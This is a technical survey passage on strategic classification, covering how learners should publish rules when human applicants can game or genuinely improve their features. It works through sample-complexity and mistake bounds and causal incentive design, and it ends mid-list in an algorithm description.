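A proper learner can't avoid the condition by choosing its rule at random, although this does work in a closely related problem. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies learners that see only positive examples of agents who don't move. One of its classes consists of rules on the whole numbers that accept only 1, only 2, or 1 and 2 together with one larger number. If a sample contains many 1s and 2s and nothing else, the learner should accept both, but every rule that does so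 also accepts a larger number. The learner picks that number at random from a long list. Its choice is probably wrong, but few agents are likely to be there, so the error is small. The example disproved a conjecture by Natarajan that forbidding false positives makes no difference to which classes are learnable in this setting.

If agents can improve, the random choice doesn't help. If the classifier wrongly accepts even one number, every rejected agent who can reach that number will move to it, however few agents started there.

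### Learners that may publish any rule

The example of the two courses is a counterexample to Sharma and Sun's claim that any class an improper learner can learn for every movement set is also properly learnable. An improper learner can reject everyone until it sees an applicant who took a course, which identifies the true rule. Until then it makes mistakes only about applicants who have already taken the right course, so its error is small unless such applicants are common, in which case it soon sees one. This works for every movement set because the learner never accepts an unqualified applicant. A proper learner must accept one of the courses and can be wrong about everyone. Sharma and Sun show that the learner must avoid false positives, but then apply the condition for one-sided learning that holds only for proper learners.

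The same idea works for many other classes. The learner accepts a point only if every rule that accepts all the positive examples also accepts that point, so its improvement error is again at most its standard error. Ben-David and colleagues give the condition under which the standard error is sure to become small, which is that the class of all finite intersections of the rules has finite VC dimension. The rules for the two courses meet this condition because their intersections add only the rule that rejects everyone. Linear rules on two features don't meet it, since their intersections include polygons with any number of sides. Unions of two intervals don't meet it either, since their intersections can have any number of intervals.

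This condition is sufficient for improper learning with every movement set, but not necessary. Suppose each rule rejects exactly one whole number and accepts all the others. Intersections of these rules can reject any finite set of numbers, so they have infinite VC dimension. But a single negative example identifies the true rule, so the class is nearly minimally consistent and even a proper learner can learn it.

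### Memorising the positive examples

For classes that fail these conditions, Sharma and Sun instead restrict how agents move, assuming that every agent can move anywhere within a distance r. Proper learners can still fail under this assumption. In their example, scores are uniform between 0 and 1, r is 1/2, and each rule in the class accepts everything from 1/4 to 3/4 except one point. A proper learner almost surely excludes the wrong point and so accepts the one that is truly negative. At least a quarter of the agents can move to that point, so the worst-case error is at least 1/4.

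An improper learner can memorise the positive examples and accept only those points, as the learner on a graph did. Here one positive example is enough, because all truly positive agents are within 1/2 of it and anyone else who moves there becomes qualified. Five examples include a positive one with probability 97 per cent, so a sample of five very likely gives zero error.

As on the graph, the only possible errors are truly positive agents with no positive example within reach. To bound their number, Sharma and Sun use a condition called coverability. The truly positive agents are coverable if N balls of radius r/2 contain all but a share ε of them, and each ball contains at least a share β. Any two points in the same ball are at most r apart, so one positive example in a ball serves everyone in it. A sample of m positive examples misses a given ball with probability at most e^(−βm). With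 N balls, the chance of missing any of them falls to δ once m reaches

(1/β)·ln(N/δ).

The error is then at most ε, and it is zero if the balls cover all the truly positive agents. The total sample has to be larger than m because it also includes negative examples, but only by a constant factor if truly positive agents are a fixed share of the population.

In the hiring test, the qualified candidates score between 0.60 and 1 and can move by 0.05. Eight intervals of length 0.05 cover them, and each holds 5 per cent of all candidates. The probability that a sample of m examples misses at least one interval is at most 8·0.95^m, which falls below 5 per cent at m = 99. Publishing the lowest passing score takes only 59 examples, because that method uses the fact that the true rule is a cut-off. The memorising learner doesn't use this fact, so it would do just as well if the qualified candidates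 were in eight separate intervals of the same length.

The bound doesn't depend on the VC dimension, so memorising works even for classes whose VC dimension is infinite. It also works for movement sets of other shapes, provided each contains a ball of radius r. Giving agents more freedom to move can only reduce the error of memorising, whereas under gaming it usually increases error.

The disadvantage is that the number of examples needed grows quickly with the number of features. Suppose everyone is truly positive, features are uniform between 0 and 1, and the reach is still 0.05. With two features, a grid of 841 squares is fine enough that everyone in a square can reach everyone else in it, and the formula gives about 8,200 examples. With five features, the grid needs about 185 million cells, and the formula gives about 4 billion examples.

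Sharma and Sun proved that, in the worst case, no learner can do much better under coverability alone. They place 1/β points more than r apart, each with a share β of the agents, and allow every possible labelling. As with the separate groups on a graph, a learner has to guess the label of any point it hasn't seen. To be sure of an error below β, it has to see every point, which takes on the order of (1/β)·log(1/β) examples. With 100 points, this takes 519 draws on average, and the upper bound for 95 per cent confidence is 760.

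### Open questions

Attias and colleagues left open which classes an improper learner can learn when given both the class and the movement sets. Sharma and Sun's result on memorising answers this only in part, because it depends on the distribution and makes no use of the class. Linear rules on a sphere, for example, can be learned from a number of examples roughly proportional to the number of features, while memorising needs a number that grows exponentially with the number of features. There is no general theory yet of how much using the structure of a class can reduce the number of examples needed. Sharma and Sun's exact condition for proper learners also covers only classes that are learnable for every movement set. A class that fails this condition may still be learnable for the moves that agents can actually make.

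Ashkezari and Ben-David have since found a dimension that depends on both the class and the movement sets and applies to infinite classes and unlimited numbers of moves. It gives the exact number of mistakes the best deterministic learner makes when agents arrive one at a time and some rule in the class is perfect. But that learner sees each agent's features before choosing a rule for that agent, so it can accept one point for one agent and a different point for the next. A PAC learner must publish a single rule for everyone, and no such dimension is known for that case.

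## Noisy labels and people who arrive one at a time

The results on zero error assume that every training label is correct, but in practice some are wrong. Sharma and Sun give the example of a weak student who studied a small part of the syllabus and happened to get questions on that part. A conservative learner treats every positive example as correct, so it would take this student's result as proof that others at the same position deserve acceptance.

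Suppose 10 per cent of the labels in the hiring test are wrong. A sample of 59 candidates contains about 35 unqualified ones, and three or four of these are wrongly labelled positive. The lowest passing score is then about 0.16 on average, far below the true cut-off of 0.60. This score falls towards zero as the sample grows.

Memorising the positive examples also fails. If one wrong label leads the learner to accept a score of exactly 0.30, everyone between 0.25 and 0.35 can move there, which can raise the error by as much as 10 percentage points.

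### Linear rules with noisy labels

Two models of label noise are common. Under uniform flips, every label is wrong with the same probability ν < 1/2. Under Massart noise, the probability can vary from point to point but never exceeds ν. Uniform flips are a special case of Massart noise, and *Optimal SQ Lower Bounds for Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2022) calls their uniformity unrealistic. In both models, the best rule gives each point its more likely label, and its error rate, OPT, is the average probability of a flip.

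With a finite sample, an ordinary learner can only get within some ε of OPT. Sharma and Sun proved that a learner can match the best rule exactly if agents really improve. They assume that the best rule is linear with a cut-off of zero and that agents can turn their feature vectors by an angle of up to r, as in the earlier result on a sphere. The features must also follow an isotropic log-concave distribution, such as a standard normal. In such a distribution, the logarithm of the density is concave, which rules out separate clusters and heavy tails, and the features are uncorrelated with mean 0 and variance 1.

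The method has two stages. The learner finds an approximately correct rule and then publishes a more cautious one:

1. An ordinary noise-tolerant learner finds a linear rule with error at most OPT + ε.
2. Wherever this rule disagrees with the best one, it is wrong with probability at least 1 − ν, while the best rule is wrong with probability at most ν. Each disagreement therefore adds at least 1 − 2ν to the error, so the two rules disagree on at most ε/(1 − 2ν) of agents.
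3. Under these distributions, the share of agents on which two linear rules disagree is proportional, within constant factors, to the angle between their weight vectors. Balcan and Haghtalab (2020), in *Noise in Classification*, list this among the standard properties. A small enough ε therefore brings the learned weight vector within any chosen angle θ of the best one.
4. The learner accepts a point only if every linear rule within θ of the learned one accepts it. The best rule is among them, so it also accepts every point that the learner accepts.
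5. An agent whom the best rule accepts starts at most 90 degrees plus θ from the learned weight vector. To be accepted, it has to get within 90 degrees minus θ, so a turn of 2θ is always enough.

Sharma and Sun set θ equal to r, but some qualified agents would then have to turn by up to 2r. Setting θ to r/2 fixes the proof and changes the number of examples only by a constant factor.

Suppose agents can turn by 0.1 radians, features are standard normal and 10 per cent of labels are flipped. The learner then needs θ = 0.05, at which the published rule and the best rule disagree on 1.6 per cent of agents. An ordinary rule within 1.3 percentage points of OPT is accurate enough. If nobody moved, that rule could have an excess error of 1.3 points. With movement, every agent ends up at a point where the two rules agree, so only noise causes mistakes. Under uniform flips, the error is exactly 10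 per cent.

Massart noise complicates this result, because an agent that moves takes on the noise level of its new position. If labels are wrong 5 per cent of the time at its old position and 20 per cent at its new one, its chance of being misclassified rises. The published rule still gives the more likely label wherever agents end up, but its total error can be above or below OPT for their starting positions.

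### How many noisy examples

Sharma and Sun obtain their sample sizes by plugging the required accuracy into known results for the standard setting. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, so its last two columns only show how fast the numbers grow. Those columns use d = 10 features and a reach of r = 0.1.

| Noise | Examples needed | ν = 0.1 | ν = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform flips | d / (r(1 − 2ν)) | 125 | 500 |
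| Massart | d / (r²(1 − 2ν)²) | 1,600 | 25,000 |

The figure for Massart noise is probably too high. *Active and passive learning of linear separators under log-concave distributions* (2012) shows that, at a fixed noise level, on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples are enough for these distributions, which would replace r² with r. The figure for uniform flips is too low when ν is close to 1/2, because it then takes on the order of 1/(1 − 2ν)² labels to identify the more likely label.

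These figures don't include computing time. *Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise Under Structured Distributions* (2020) gives a polynomial-time method, but the number of examples it needs grows with d/ε⁴.

When agents game the classifier, learners also tolerate some noise but don't reach the best error exactly. In *The Active and Noise-Tolerant Strategic Perceptron*, features are uniform in a d-dimensional ball and the learner chooses which agents' labels to request. With about d·ln(1/ε) labels, its error is within ε of the best linear rule's, provided the share of noisy labels is at most about ε. The learner requests labels only for rejected agents near the boundary, because they have not moved and their features are genuine. Ignoring accepted agents loses no information, because the boundary passes through the origin and every point on one side has an equally informative mirror image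 on the other.

### Agents who arrive one at a time

So far the learner has trained on a sample and then published one rule. In online learning, the learner publishes a rule in each round, an agent responds, and the learner finds out whether it made a mistake. There is no separate training sample or fixed distribution, and the agents may arrive in the least favourable order. A mistake bound limits the total number of mistakes, however long the sequence.

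Suppose H is finite and contains a perfect rule. If nobody moves, the learner can keep every rule that has been right so far and give each agent the label that most of these rules give. Each time this label is wrong, so are at least half of the remaining rules, and the learner discards them. If it starts with 1,024 rules, it therefore makes at most 10 mistakes.

Sharma and Sun show that this method can fail forever when agents improve. Their example is a star graph, with one central node joined to several others. Suppose the centre represents applicants who have taken no course, and each applicant can take one of four courses. Three of the courses qualify people for the job and one is useless. The class contains four rules, which all reject applicants with no course. Each rule also rejects applicants who took one of the courses, a different one for each rule, and accepts those who took any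 of the other three.

For each course, three of the four rules accept it, so the majority vote accepts every course. An applicant with no course may take the useless one, and the learner wrongly accepts them. But every rule correctly rejects the applicant's starting position, so the learner discards none of them and makes the same mistake with every later applicant.

### Accepting only with a large majority

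Sharma and Sun's remedy is a risk-averse vote. The learner accepts a node only if at least Δ/(Δ + 1) of the remaining rules accept it, where Δ is the largest number of neighbours of any node. With four courses the threshold is 4/5, and only 3/4 of the rules accept each course, so at first the learner rejects everyone. Once it wrongly rejects someone who took a useful course, it discards the rule that rejects that course. The other three rules accept the course, so later applicants can safely take it.

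The learner also changes how it discards rules. After a mistake, there are three possibilities:

- **It accepted an unqualified agent who had not moved.** It discards the rules that accept that node, which are at least Δ/(Δ + 1) of the total.
- **It rejected a qualified agent who had no accepted neighbour.** It discards the rules that reject that node, which are more than 1/(Δ + 1) of the total.
- **It rejected an agent's starting node, and the agent could move to a node that it wrongly accepted.** The learner doesn't know which accepted neighbour was the bad one, so it discards the rules that accept all of them. At most 1/(Δ + 1) of the rules reject any one accepted neighbour. There are at most Δ such neighbours, so at least 1/(Δ + 1) of the rules accept them all.

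The true rule survives in each case, and each mistake leaves at most Δ/(Δ + 1) of the rules. After M mistakes, then,

|H|·(Δ/(Δ + 1))^M ≥ 1, which gives M ≤ ln|H| / ln(1 + 1/Δ) ≤ (Δ + 1)·ln|H|.

With 1,024 rules and at most four neighbours, the middle expression is 31.06, so the learner makes at most 31 mistakes, compared with 10 when nobody moves.

The mistake bound must depend to some extent on Δ when a deterministic learner publishes its rule before the next agent is chosen. In the course example, an adversary can choose each applicant after seeing the published rule. If the rule accepts people with no course, the adversary sends such a person, and the learner wrongly accepts them. If the rule rejects people with no course and also rejects people with some course that might be useful, the adversary sends someone who took that course and declares them qualified, which eliminates one candidate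 rule. If the rule accepts every course that might be useless, the adversary sends an applicant with no course, who can take the useless one and be wrongly accepted. Each mistake eliminates at most one of the Δ candidate rules, so the adversary can force at least Δ − 1 mistakes. Sharma and Sun state the same bound, although they misstate the rules used in their printed proof.

If no rule in H is perfect, the learner can't discard rules, because it might lose the best one. Instead, it starts each rule with a weight of 1 and halves the weight whenever it would have discarded the rule. It accepts a node if rules with at least Δ/(Δ + 1) of the total weight accept it. Sharma and Sun prove a mistake bound on the order of Δ·(OPT + log|H|), where OPT is now the number of mistakes the best rule makes. With four neighbours and 1,024 rules, their argument gives about 6.6·(OPT + 10), or 131 mistakes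 if the best rule makes 10.

This argument has to count a mistake against a rule whenever the rule mislabels the agent's starting node or a neighbour, because the learner may then halve the rule's weight even if the agent would have ended up correctly classified under it. Sharma and Sun's lower bound of Δ·OPT counts only final outcomes, so the two bounds don't quite match.

### Why gaming calls for the opposite threshold

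*Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* found a similar failure under gaming, where the majority vote is too strict. Suppose there are four certificates that change nothing about their holders, and each rule accepts the holders of only one. A qualified applicant with no certificate would get in under any of the rules by obtaining the right one, so every rule classifies the applicant correctly. But only a quarter of the rules accept each certificate, so the majority vote accepts none and wrongly rejects the applicant.

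The solution is to accept a node if at least 1/(Δ + 2) of the remaining rules accept it. The table compares the two thresholds for four neighbours and 1,024 rules.

| | Real improvement | Gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Share of rules needed to accept a node | 4/5 | 1/6 |
| What the hardest mistake reveals | Some accepted neighbour is bad | Some node within reach should have been accepted |
| Rules the learner then discards | Those that accept every accepted neighbour | Those that reject every node within reach |
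| Most mistakes if some rule is perfect | 31 | 38 |

In both cases the learner doesn't know which node was the problem, so it needs a threshold that guarantees enough rules were wrong. The lower bounds for deterministic learners under gaming are also Δ − 1 and Δ·OPT.

These bounds are for the worst graphs. *Strategic Littlestone Dimension* (Ahmadi, Yang and Zhang, 2024) gives the exact optimal mistake bound for each class and graph under gaming. It builds on the Littlestone dimension, which is the best possible mistake bound when nobody moves. The Littlestone dimension is defined using a tree of the adversary's options. Each node is an agent, with one branch for each true label, and the adversary always takes the branch that makes the learner wrong. The dimension is the greatest depth such a tree can have while every path fits some rule in the class.

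Under gaming, the tree needs more branches, with one for wrongly rejecting the agent and one for each point where the learner might wrongly accept it. The depth of the largest such tree is again the best possible mistake bound for deterministic learners. If everyone can reach every point, every rule treats all agents alike, so one mistake reveals their shared true label. The depth is then at most 1, while bounds based on Δ grow without limit.

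Seeing agents before they move also helps under gaming. Cohen and colleagues give a mistake bound on the order of d·log Δ, where d is the Littlestone dimension, for a learner that sees each agent's original features before publishing a classifier. A deterministic learner that sees the features only after the move can make on the order of d·Δ mistakes.

### Seeing the improving agent first

When improvement is real and the learner sees the agent first, the bound no longer depends on Δ. Ashkezari and Ben-David point out that the learner can then publish a rule that rejects every point except, possibly, the agent's own. Nobody moves, so any method for the standard setting works unchanged. The bound for 1,024 rules falls from 31 to 10. In the course example, it falls to one mistake, because a single wrongly accepted course identifies the true rule.

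Ashkezari and Ben-David present this as an improvement on Sharma and Sun's bound. Sharma and Sun describe a learner that sees the agent first, but their vote never uses this information, and their lower bound lets the adversary choose the agent after the rule is public. A learner that must announce its rule in advance still needs something like the risk-averse vote. Under the individual rules, nobody has a reason to improve.

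A learner can sometimes do better still by letting agents move to a point that is certainly positive. If every remaining rule accepts a point within the agent's reach, the adversary cannot make that point negative, so the learner can safely send the agent there. The exact dimension that Ashkezari and Ben-David found, the improvement Littlestone dimension, takes this into account. Its tree has the same branches as the one for gaming, but a path must fit the labels of the points where agents end up.

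The optimal learner marks a point as worth accepting if finding out that it is negative would lower the dimension of the remaining class. If several of the agent's neighbours are such points but its own position isn't, the learner accepts only one of them. This makes the agent's move predictable, and every mistake lowers the dimension by at least 1.

When a class is infinite, improvement can make the number of mistakes finite. Cut-offs on a continuous score have infinite Littlestone dimension, because an adversary can keep choosing a score between the highest known failure and the lowest known pass. Suppose that everyone can really improve by 0.05 and that a score of 1 is known to be good enough. The learner publishes the midpoint between the highest known failure and the lowest known pass, and each mistake at least halves the gap. Once the gap is at most 0.05, the learner publishes the lowest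 known pass, which everyone who deserves acceptance can reach. The learner therefore makes at most five mistakes.

### More labels, costly moves and less feedback

Ashkezari and Ben-David also allow more than two labels, ranked by how much agents want them. A conference, for example, may reject a paper or accept it as a poster, a talk or a best paper. An agent moves if doing so gets it a better label. An author therefore revises a paper only if the classifier would give the revision a label better than rejection, so the learner is wrong if the revised paper deserves rejection. If the revised paper can't deserve rejection, the adversary needs at least two other possible labels to guarantee a mistake. A tree with branches for these cases again gives the exact mistake bound.

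Moves may also take effort. Suppose a poster is worth 1 to the author, a talk 3 and a best-paper award 5, while revising takes effort equivalent to 2. The author revises only for a talk or an award, so the learner is also wrong if the revised paper deserves a poster. The corresponding tree includes this case, and its depth is again the best possible bound.

With more than two labels, the learner may be told the correct label after a mistake or only that its prediction was wrong, which is called bandit feedback. Bandit feedback has its own exact dimension, and with k labels it increases the optimal number of mistakes by at most a factor of order Δ·k·log k.

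All these results assume that the learner is deterministic, knows the graph and has a perfect rule in its class. Ashkezari and Ben-David leave open what happens without these assumptions. They also leave open the case where agents can see only past classifiers, which Shao and colleagues studied for agents who game the classifier.

### Choosing rules at random

A deterministic learner is predictable, so an adversary can pick an agent that defeats its next rule. A randomised learner draws its rule at random. The adversary knows the probabilities but has to choose the agent before the draw. The agent then sees the drawn rule and responds to it. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) quantifies how much randomising helps when agents game the rule.

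If some rule is perfect, the learner occasionally accepts everyone. Nobody moves in those rounds, so it can discard every rule that was wrong about the agent. In the other rounds it publishes one of the remaining rules at random. If most of these rules are right about the next agent, the published rule probably is too. If many are wrong, a round of accepting everyone eliminates many of them. With T agents, the expected number of mistakes is at most on the order of √(T·log|H|), and a version for infinite classes achieves √(T·d·log Δ).

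Randomness helps only in fairly short sequences. Hutton and colleagues proved that on some graphs every learner makes at least on the order of min{√(T·d), d·Δ} mistakes. With d = 1 and Δ = 100, randomness can make a large difference only for roughly the first 10,000 agents. After that, every learner makes at least on the order of Δ mistakes on these graphs.

Randomising has a more lasting benefit when no rule is perfect. Hutton and colleagues give a randomised learner that makes on the order of √(T·log|H|) more mistakes than the best rule, where T is the number of agents and H is the set of rules. This is the same rate as in the standard setting. Suppose there are a million agents, 1,024 rules and four neighbours, and the best rule makes 10,000 mistakes. An adversary can force a deterministic learner to make 40,000 mistakes on some graphs, while the randomised learner makes about 10,000 plus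 a small multiple of 2,600. To achieve this rate in general, the learner must be improper, meaning it can use rules outside H, because it relies on a rule that accepts everyone.

The learner also relies on agents seeing the rule after the draw. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* shows that if agents respond to the probabilities instead, the learner can again be forced to make about Δ/2 times as many mistakes as the best rule. Sharma and Sun suggest that randomness might remove the factor of Δ from their bound for agents who really improve, but they leave this open.

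## When a move is partly gaming and partly improvement

So far, every move has been either gaming or real improvement. But a job applicant who wants a higher test score can often choose between studying, which makes them better at the job, and coaching in test tricks, which doesn't. The employer sees only the score. Suppose an hour of study raises the score by 2 points and an hour of coaching raises it by 3. Applicants will then choose coaching, wherever the employer puts the cut-off.

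A second measure can change this. Suppose the employer adds an interview, and an hour of study raises both the test mark and the interview mark by 2 points. An hour of coaching raises only the test mark, by 3 points, and an hour of memorising answers raises only the interview mark, also by 3 points. If both marks have a weight of 1/2, an hour of study adds 2 points to the total and an hour of either trick adds 1.5. Applicants now study, although study is the slower way to raise either mark.

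### When a rule can make people study

*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) gives a general account of such cases. The numbers above come from its classroom example, where a student can study, cheat on a test or copy homework. In the model, an agent divides a fixed number of hours among several activities. If it spends x_j hours on activity j, feature i takes the value

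F_i = f_i(Σ_j α_ji·x_j),

where α_ji is the contribution of an hour of activity j to feature i, and f_i is an increasing function that may have diminishing returns. The evaluator sees the features but not the hours. It announces a rule that turns features into a score, and the agent chooses the hours that give it the highest score. The rule must be monotone, which means that higher features never lower the score and that raising at least one of them always increases it.

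Whether any such rule can induce study depends on how quickly the agent can get the same marks from tricks. In the example, an hour of study adds 2 points to each mark. Getting those points from tricks takes 80 minutes, 40 of coaching and 40 of memorising, so studying is faster. If each trick earned 5 points an hour, the tricks would take only 48 minutes. An applicant could then use tricks instead of an hour of study and spend the remaining 12 minutes raising both marks further, so no monotone rule could make anyone study. With only the test, 40 minutes of coaching replaces an hour of study, which is why moving the cut-off didn't help.

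Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that the converse also holds. If no replacement takes less than a full hour, some rule leads the agent to spend all its time studying, and a weighted sum of the features is enough. Their proof uses linear programming. Finding the quickest replacement is a linear program, and its dual assigns points to each feature so that study earns as much as possible while no activity earns more than 1 point per hour. The two programs have the same optimal value, so if the quickest replacement takes a full hour, the points can be assigned so that study earns 1 per hour and nothing earns more. Adjusting these points for diminishing returns gives the weights.

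The table gives the test weights that lead applicants to study when returns don't diminish and the two weights add up to 1. At either end of a range, applicants are indifferent between studying and using a trick.

| Points per hour from coaching | Points per hour from memorising | Time to replace an hour of study | Test weights that induce study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 80 minutes | 1/3 to 2/3 |
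| 4 | 4 | 60 minutes | 1/2 only |
| 6 | 3 | 60 minutes | 1/3 only |
| 5 | 5 | 48 minutes | None |

In the first row, the employer can still choose whichever weight in the range best fits data on past employees.

An evaluator may be able to encourage either of two activities alone but not both together. Suppose an hour of mathematics practice raises the mathematics mark by 3 points, an hour of writing practice raises the writing mark by 3, and an hour spent on a test trick raises both by 2. A rule that counts only one of the marks makes people practise that subject. But no rule makes people practise both, because half an hour of each adds 1.5 points to each mark, and the trick does the same in 45 minutes. Kleinberg and Raghavan's printed proof gives 40 minutes instead of 45, which isn't quite enough, but their conclusion holds. They use this construction to show that finding a rule that encourages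 as many desirable activities as possible, and no others, is NP-hard.

In this model the agent always wants a higher score, and Kleinberg and Raghavan leave the case of accept-or-reject decisions as an open question. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) considers agents who work just enough to pass with reasonably high probability, and who may not fully know the classifier or how the features affect one another. In the simplest case, with a linear rule and fixed gains per hour, applicants who respond to a cut-off still choose the activity that adds most to their score per hour. The weights in the table therefore still work, but only for applicants who start close enough to the cut-off for passing to be worth the effort.

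Kleinberg and Raghavan also assume that all agents have the same options and that the evaluator knows every α_ji. An applicant with a better coach than the employer expected may still choose coaching.

### Why the designer has to know causes

The employer in the example knows that study, unlike coaching, makes better workers. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) examines what happens without such knowledge. The paper defines the improvement due to a classifier as the average outcome after people respond to it minus the average outcome before. A classifier encourages improvement if this difference is positive, and gaming otherwise.

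They give the example of a software company that considers applicants' contributions to open-source projects. Contributing may build skill, or skilled people may contribute more. Suppose skill and contributions, each measured in standard deviations, follow normal distributions with a correlation of 0.5. If contributions build skill, an applicant who adds one unit of contributions gains half a unit of skill on average. If skill leads to contributions, the applicant gains no skill. Data on past applicants would look the same in both cases.

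The improvement error in the earlier sections avoids this problem by assuming a rule f* that gives the correct label for every feature vector. Miller and colleagues point out that this is the strongest possible causal model, because the features then completely determine the outcome. The gaming error rests on the opposite assumption, that changing the features has no effect on the outcome.

Restricting a classifier to causal features isn't always necessary. Suppose knowledge improves job performance, and better performers make more open-source contributions, which don't themselves affect performance. The company rewards each unit of contributions with one unit of benefit. Changing knowledge by a and contributions by b costs

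a² − ab + b²/2.

The middle term lowers the cost of raising a and b together, perhaps because people learn while contributing. Applicants do best with a = 1 and b = 2, which costs 1, whereas two units of contributions without learning would cost 2. They therefore become more knowledgeable, although the company never measures knowledge. If the middle term were +ab, because contributing took time away from learning, their best response would be a = −1 and b = 2, and the same rule would make them worse at the job.

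Miller and colleagues proved that designing incentives for improvement is at least as hard as working out causes. Anyone with an efficient general method for finding classifiers that lead to improvement could use it to discover which variables affect which others. For example, if applicants can change only their contributions, a classifier can lead to improvement only if contributions affect skill. A method that correctly determines whether such a classifier exists would therefore also show whether contributions affect skill. Data collected before people respond to the classifier generally can't show this.

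### Successive rules as experiments

An employer can collect other data by publishing its rule. Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod (2020), in *Causal Strategic Linear Regression*, point out that publishing a rule is an intervention, since people respond to it and the decision-maker later sees their outcomes.

In their model, each activity can change several features at once, including some the decision-maker never sees. The outcome is a weighted sum of all the features plus noise. Agents maximize their score minus half the squared length of their effort vector, so their effort grows in proportion to the weights in the published rule. The rise in the average outcome is therefore a linear function of those weights, and the decision-maker can learn this function by testing rules that use one feature at a time.

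Suppose an employer scores applicants on a test and a portfolio. It tells one group that only the test counts and another that only the portfolio counts, and compares both with applicants who had no reason to respond. If average job performance rises by 0.3 in the test group and 0.4 in the portfolio group, then putting weight v on the test and w on the portfolio raises it by 0.3v + 0.4w. Shavit and colleagues limit the weight vector to length 1, because larger rewards would otherwise always produce more effort. The best weights are then 0.6 for the test and 0.8 for the portfolio, which raise performance by 0.5.

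The employer doesn't need to know what the applicants did. If everyone in the test group bought coaching, performance in that group wouldn't rise and the test would get a weight of zero. The comparison also remains valid when some features are hidden. Hidden features are a serious problem for ordinary regression because it gives weight to a visible feature that is correlated with a hidden cause. People can then change the visible feature without changing the hidden cause, which breaks the correlation.

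With this method, the employer has to wait for outcomes and tolerate some bad decisions, because it judges each group on a single measure in the meantime. The best rule for improving people may also predict poorly. For example, a feature that nobody can change may predict well, but rewarding it motivates no one. Shavit and colleagues show that the best rule for outcomes, the most accurate rule and the true causal weights can all differ.

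It can also be unclear which features are causal. Both study and coaching can raise a test score, and the employer observes neither. *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) concludes that it is sometimes meaningless to call an observed feature causal or non-causal, and models the change in outcomes with probabilities instead. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) keeps the distinction and adds unobserved features as a third type. Its learner has to account both for people changing their features in response to the classifier and for some of those changes altering their outcomes.

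### Aiming for more qualified people

If people can improve, an employer may care more about how many good workers it ends up with than about its error rate. Haghtalab and colleagues (2020) study this goal and, according to Attias and colleagues, ask how many examples a learner needs to maximise the number of people who are both accepted and truly qualified after improving. Shavit and colleagues say that the best linear score is easy to find in that model, so Haghtalab and colleagues focus mostly on approximating the best linear accept-or-reject rule.

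The two goals differ in the hiring test. Every cut-off from 0.60 to 0.65 has zero improvement error, but these cut-offs don't all produce the same number of qualified people. At 0.60, the 45 per cent of all candidates who start at 0.55 or above end up hired and qualified. At 0.65 the figure is 40 per cent, because the candidates who move were already qualified. An employer that wants as many qualified people as possible should therefore publish exactly 0.60. If it publishes 0.599 by mistake, the figure drops to 40 per cent. The goals don't conflict here, since 0.60 is best for both, and Attias and colleagues show that a learner can also achieve both in their graph model.

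The goals can conflict when the same people can either game or improve. Suppose a firm has 50 applicants. Thirty are qualified and hold certificate B, but can't obtain certificate A. The other twenty are unqualified, and acceptance is worth 1 to each of them. They can study for A at a cost of 0.8, which would qualify them, or forge B at a cost of 0.5. If the firm accepts either certificate, all twenty forge B, and it hires them along with the thirty qualified applicants. If it accepts only A, the twenty study and become qualified, and the firm hires them but loses the original thirty.

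*On Classification of Strategic Agents Who Can Both Game and Improve* (Ahmadi et al., 2022) proposes classifiers that balance accepting qualified people with rejecting unqualified ones. Naggita, a co-author, continues this work, aiming to classify everyone accurately while penalising gaming and encouraging real improvement.

### Drawing the label afresh

Shrivastava and colleagues avoid having to sort activities or features into gaming and improvement. Let η(x) be the probability that a person with features x is qualified, in a population that hasn't yet responded to a classifier. If a person moves from x to x′, their probability of being qualified becomes η(x′).

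Suppose η is 0.3 at an applicant's starting position and 0.5 at the cut-off. Of 100 applicants who make this move, 30 were already qualified, and the model assumes that they remain so. Each of the other 70 becomes qualified with probability

(η(x′) − η(x)) / (1 − η(x)) = 0.2/0.7 ≈ 0.29,

so about 20 of them improve enough and 50 get in without being qualified. The same move is improvement for some applicants and gaming for others.

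The main assumption is a single-index model:

η(x) = g(w*·x),

where w* is a vector of non-negative weights and g is a continuous function that never decreases. Logistic regression has this form. The best rule when nobody moves is then linear, with its cut-off at the score where g reaches 1/2.

How much people improve depends on which feature they raise. Suppose the college's applicants respond by volunteering more. If volunteering has no weight in w*, their probability of being qualified doesn't change, and the move is pure gaming. The larger its weight in w*, the more they improve.

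### Bounding the number of examples

Shrivastava and colleagues first assume that the learner can look up η at any point. The learner still has to estimate how many people start in each position, and the random labels complicate this. If it drew new labels for every possible classifier, it would make infinitely many independent draws, and some bad classifier could look good by luck. So the learner draws one random number u between 0 and 1 for each training example and uses it for every classifier. A person counts as qualified after moving if they were qualified before, or if u is at most their probability of improving. Each classifier is then either right or wrong about each example, so the usual VC theory applies to these patterns of mistakes.

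To bound the VC dimension of the patterns, Shrivastava and colleagues count them. A linear rule on d features has d + 1 parameters. Everyone who moves raises the same feature, so the possible rules fall into d groups according to which feature that is. Within a group, three yes-or-no questions about an example settle whether the rule makes a mistake:

1. Does the person start below the cut-off?
2. Can they reach it?
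3. If they move, is their new probability of being qualified high enough, given u, to make them qualified?

The answer to each question depends only on the sign of an expression that is linear in the rule's parameters. This isn't obvious for the third question, because the distance the person moves involves dividing by a weight, but multiplying through by that weight makes the expression linear. With m examples there are 3m such expressions, and a standard result limits the number of sign patterns they can produce. Over all d groups, the number of patterns of mistakes is at most

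d·(24em/(d + 1))^(d+1),

where e ≈ 2.718. This is less than 2^m once m reaches 11(d + 1), so the VC dimension is below 11(d + 1).

That is at most 11 times the dimension of ordinary linear rules, so getting within ε of the best linear rule takes on the order of d/ε² examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. The proof works for any continuous, non-decreasing g.

### Learning without access to the true probabilities

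In practice, the learner has to estimate η. Shrivastava and colleagues' algorithm does so with part of the data and uses the rest to train a classifier:

1. Fit an estimate of η, for example by logistic regression, to people who haven't moved. Keep it fixed from then on.
2. For each training example, work out where the person would move under the current rule.
3. Use the estimate of η to calculate the probability q that the person is qualified after the move. Someone who was already qualified has q = 1.
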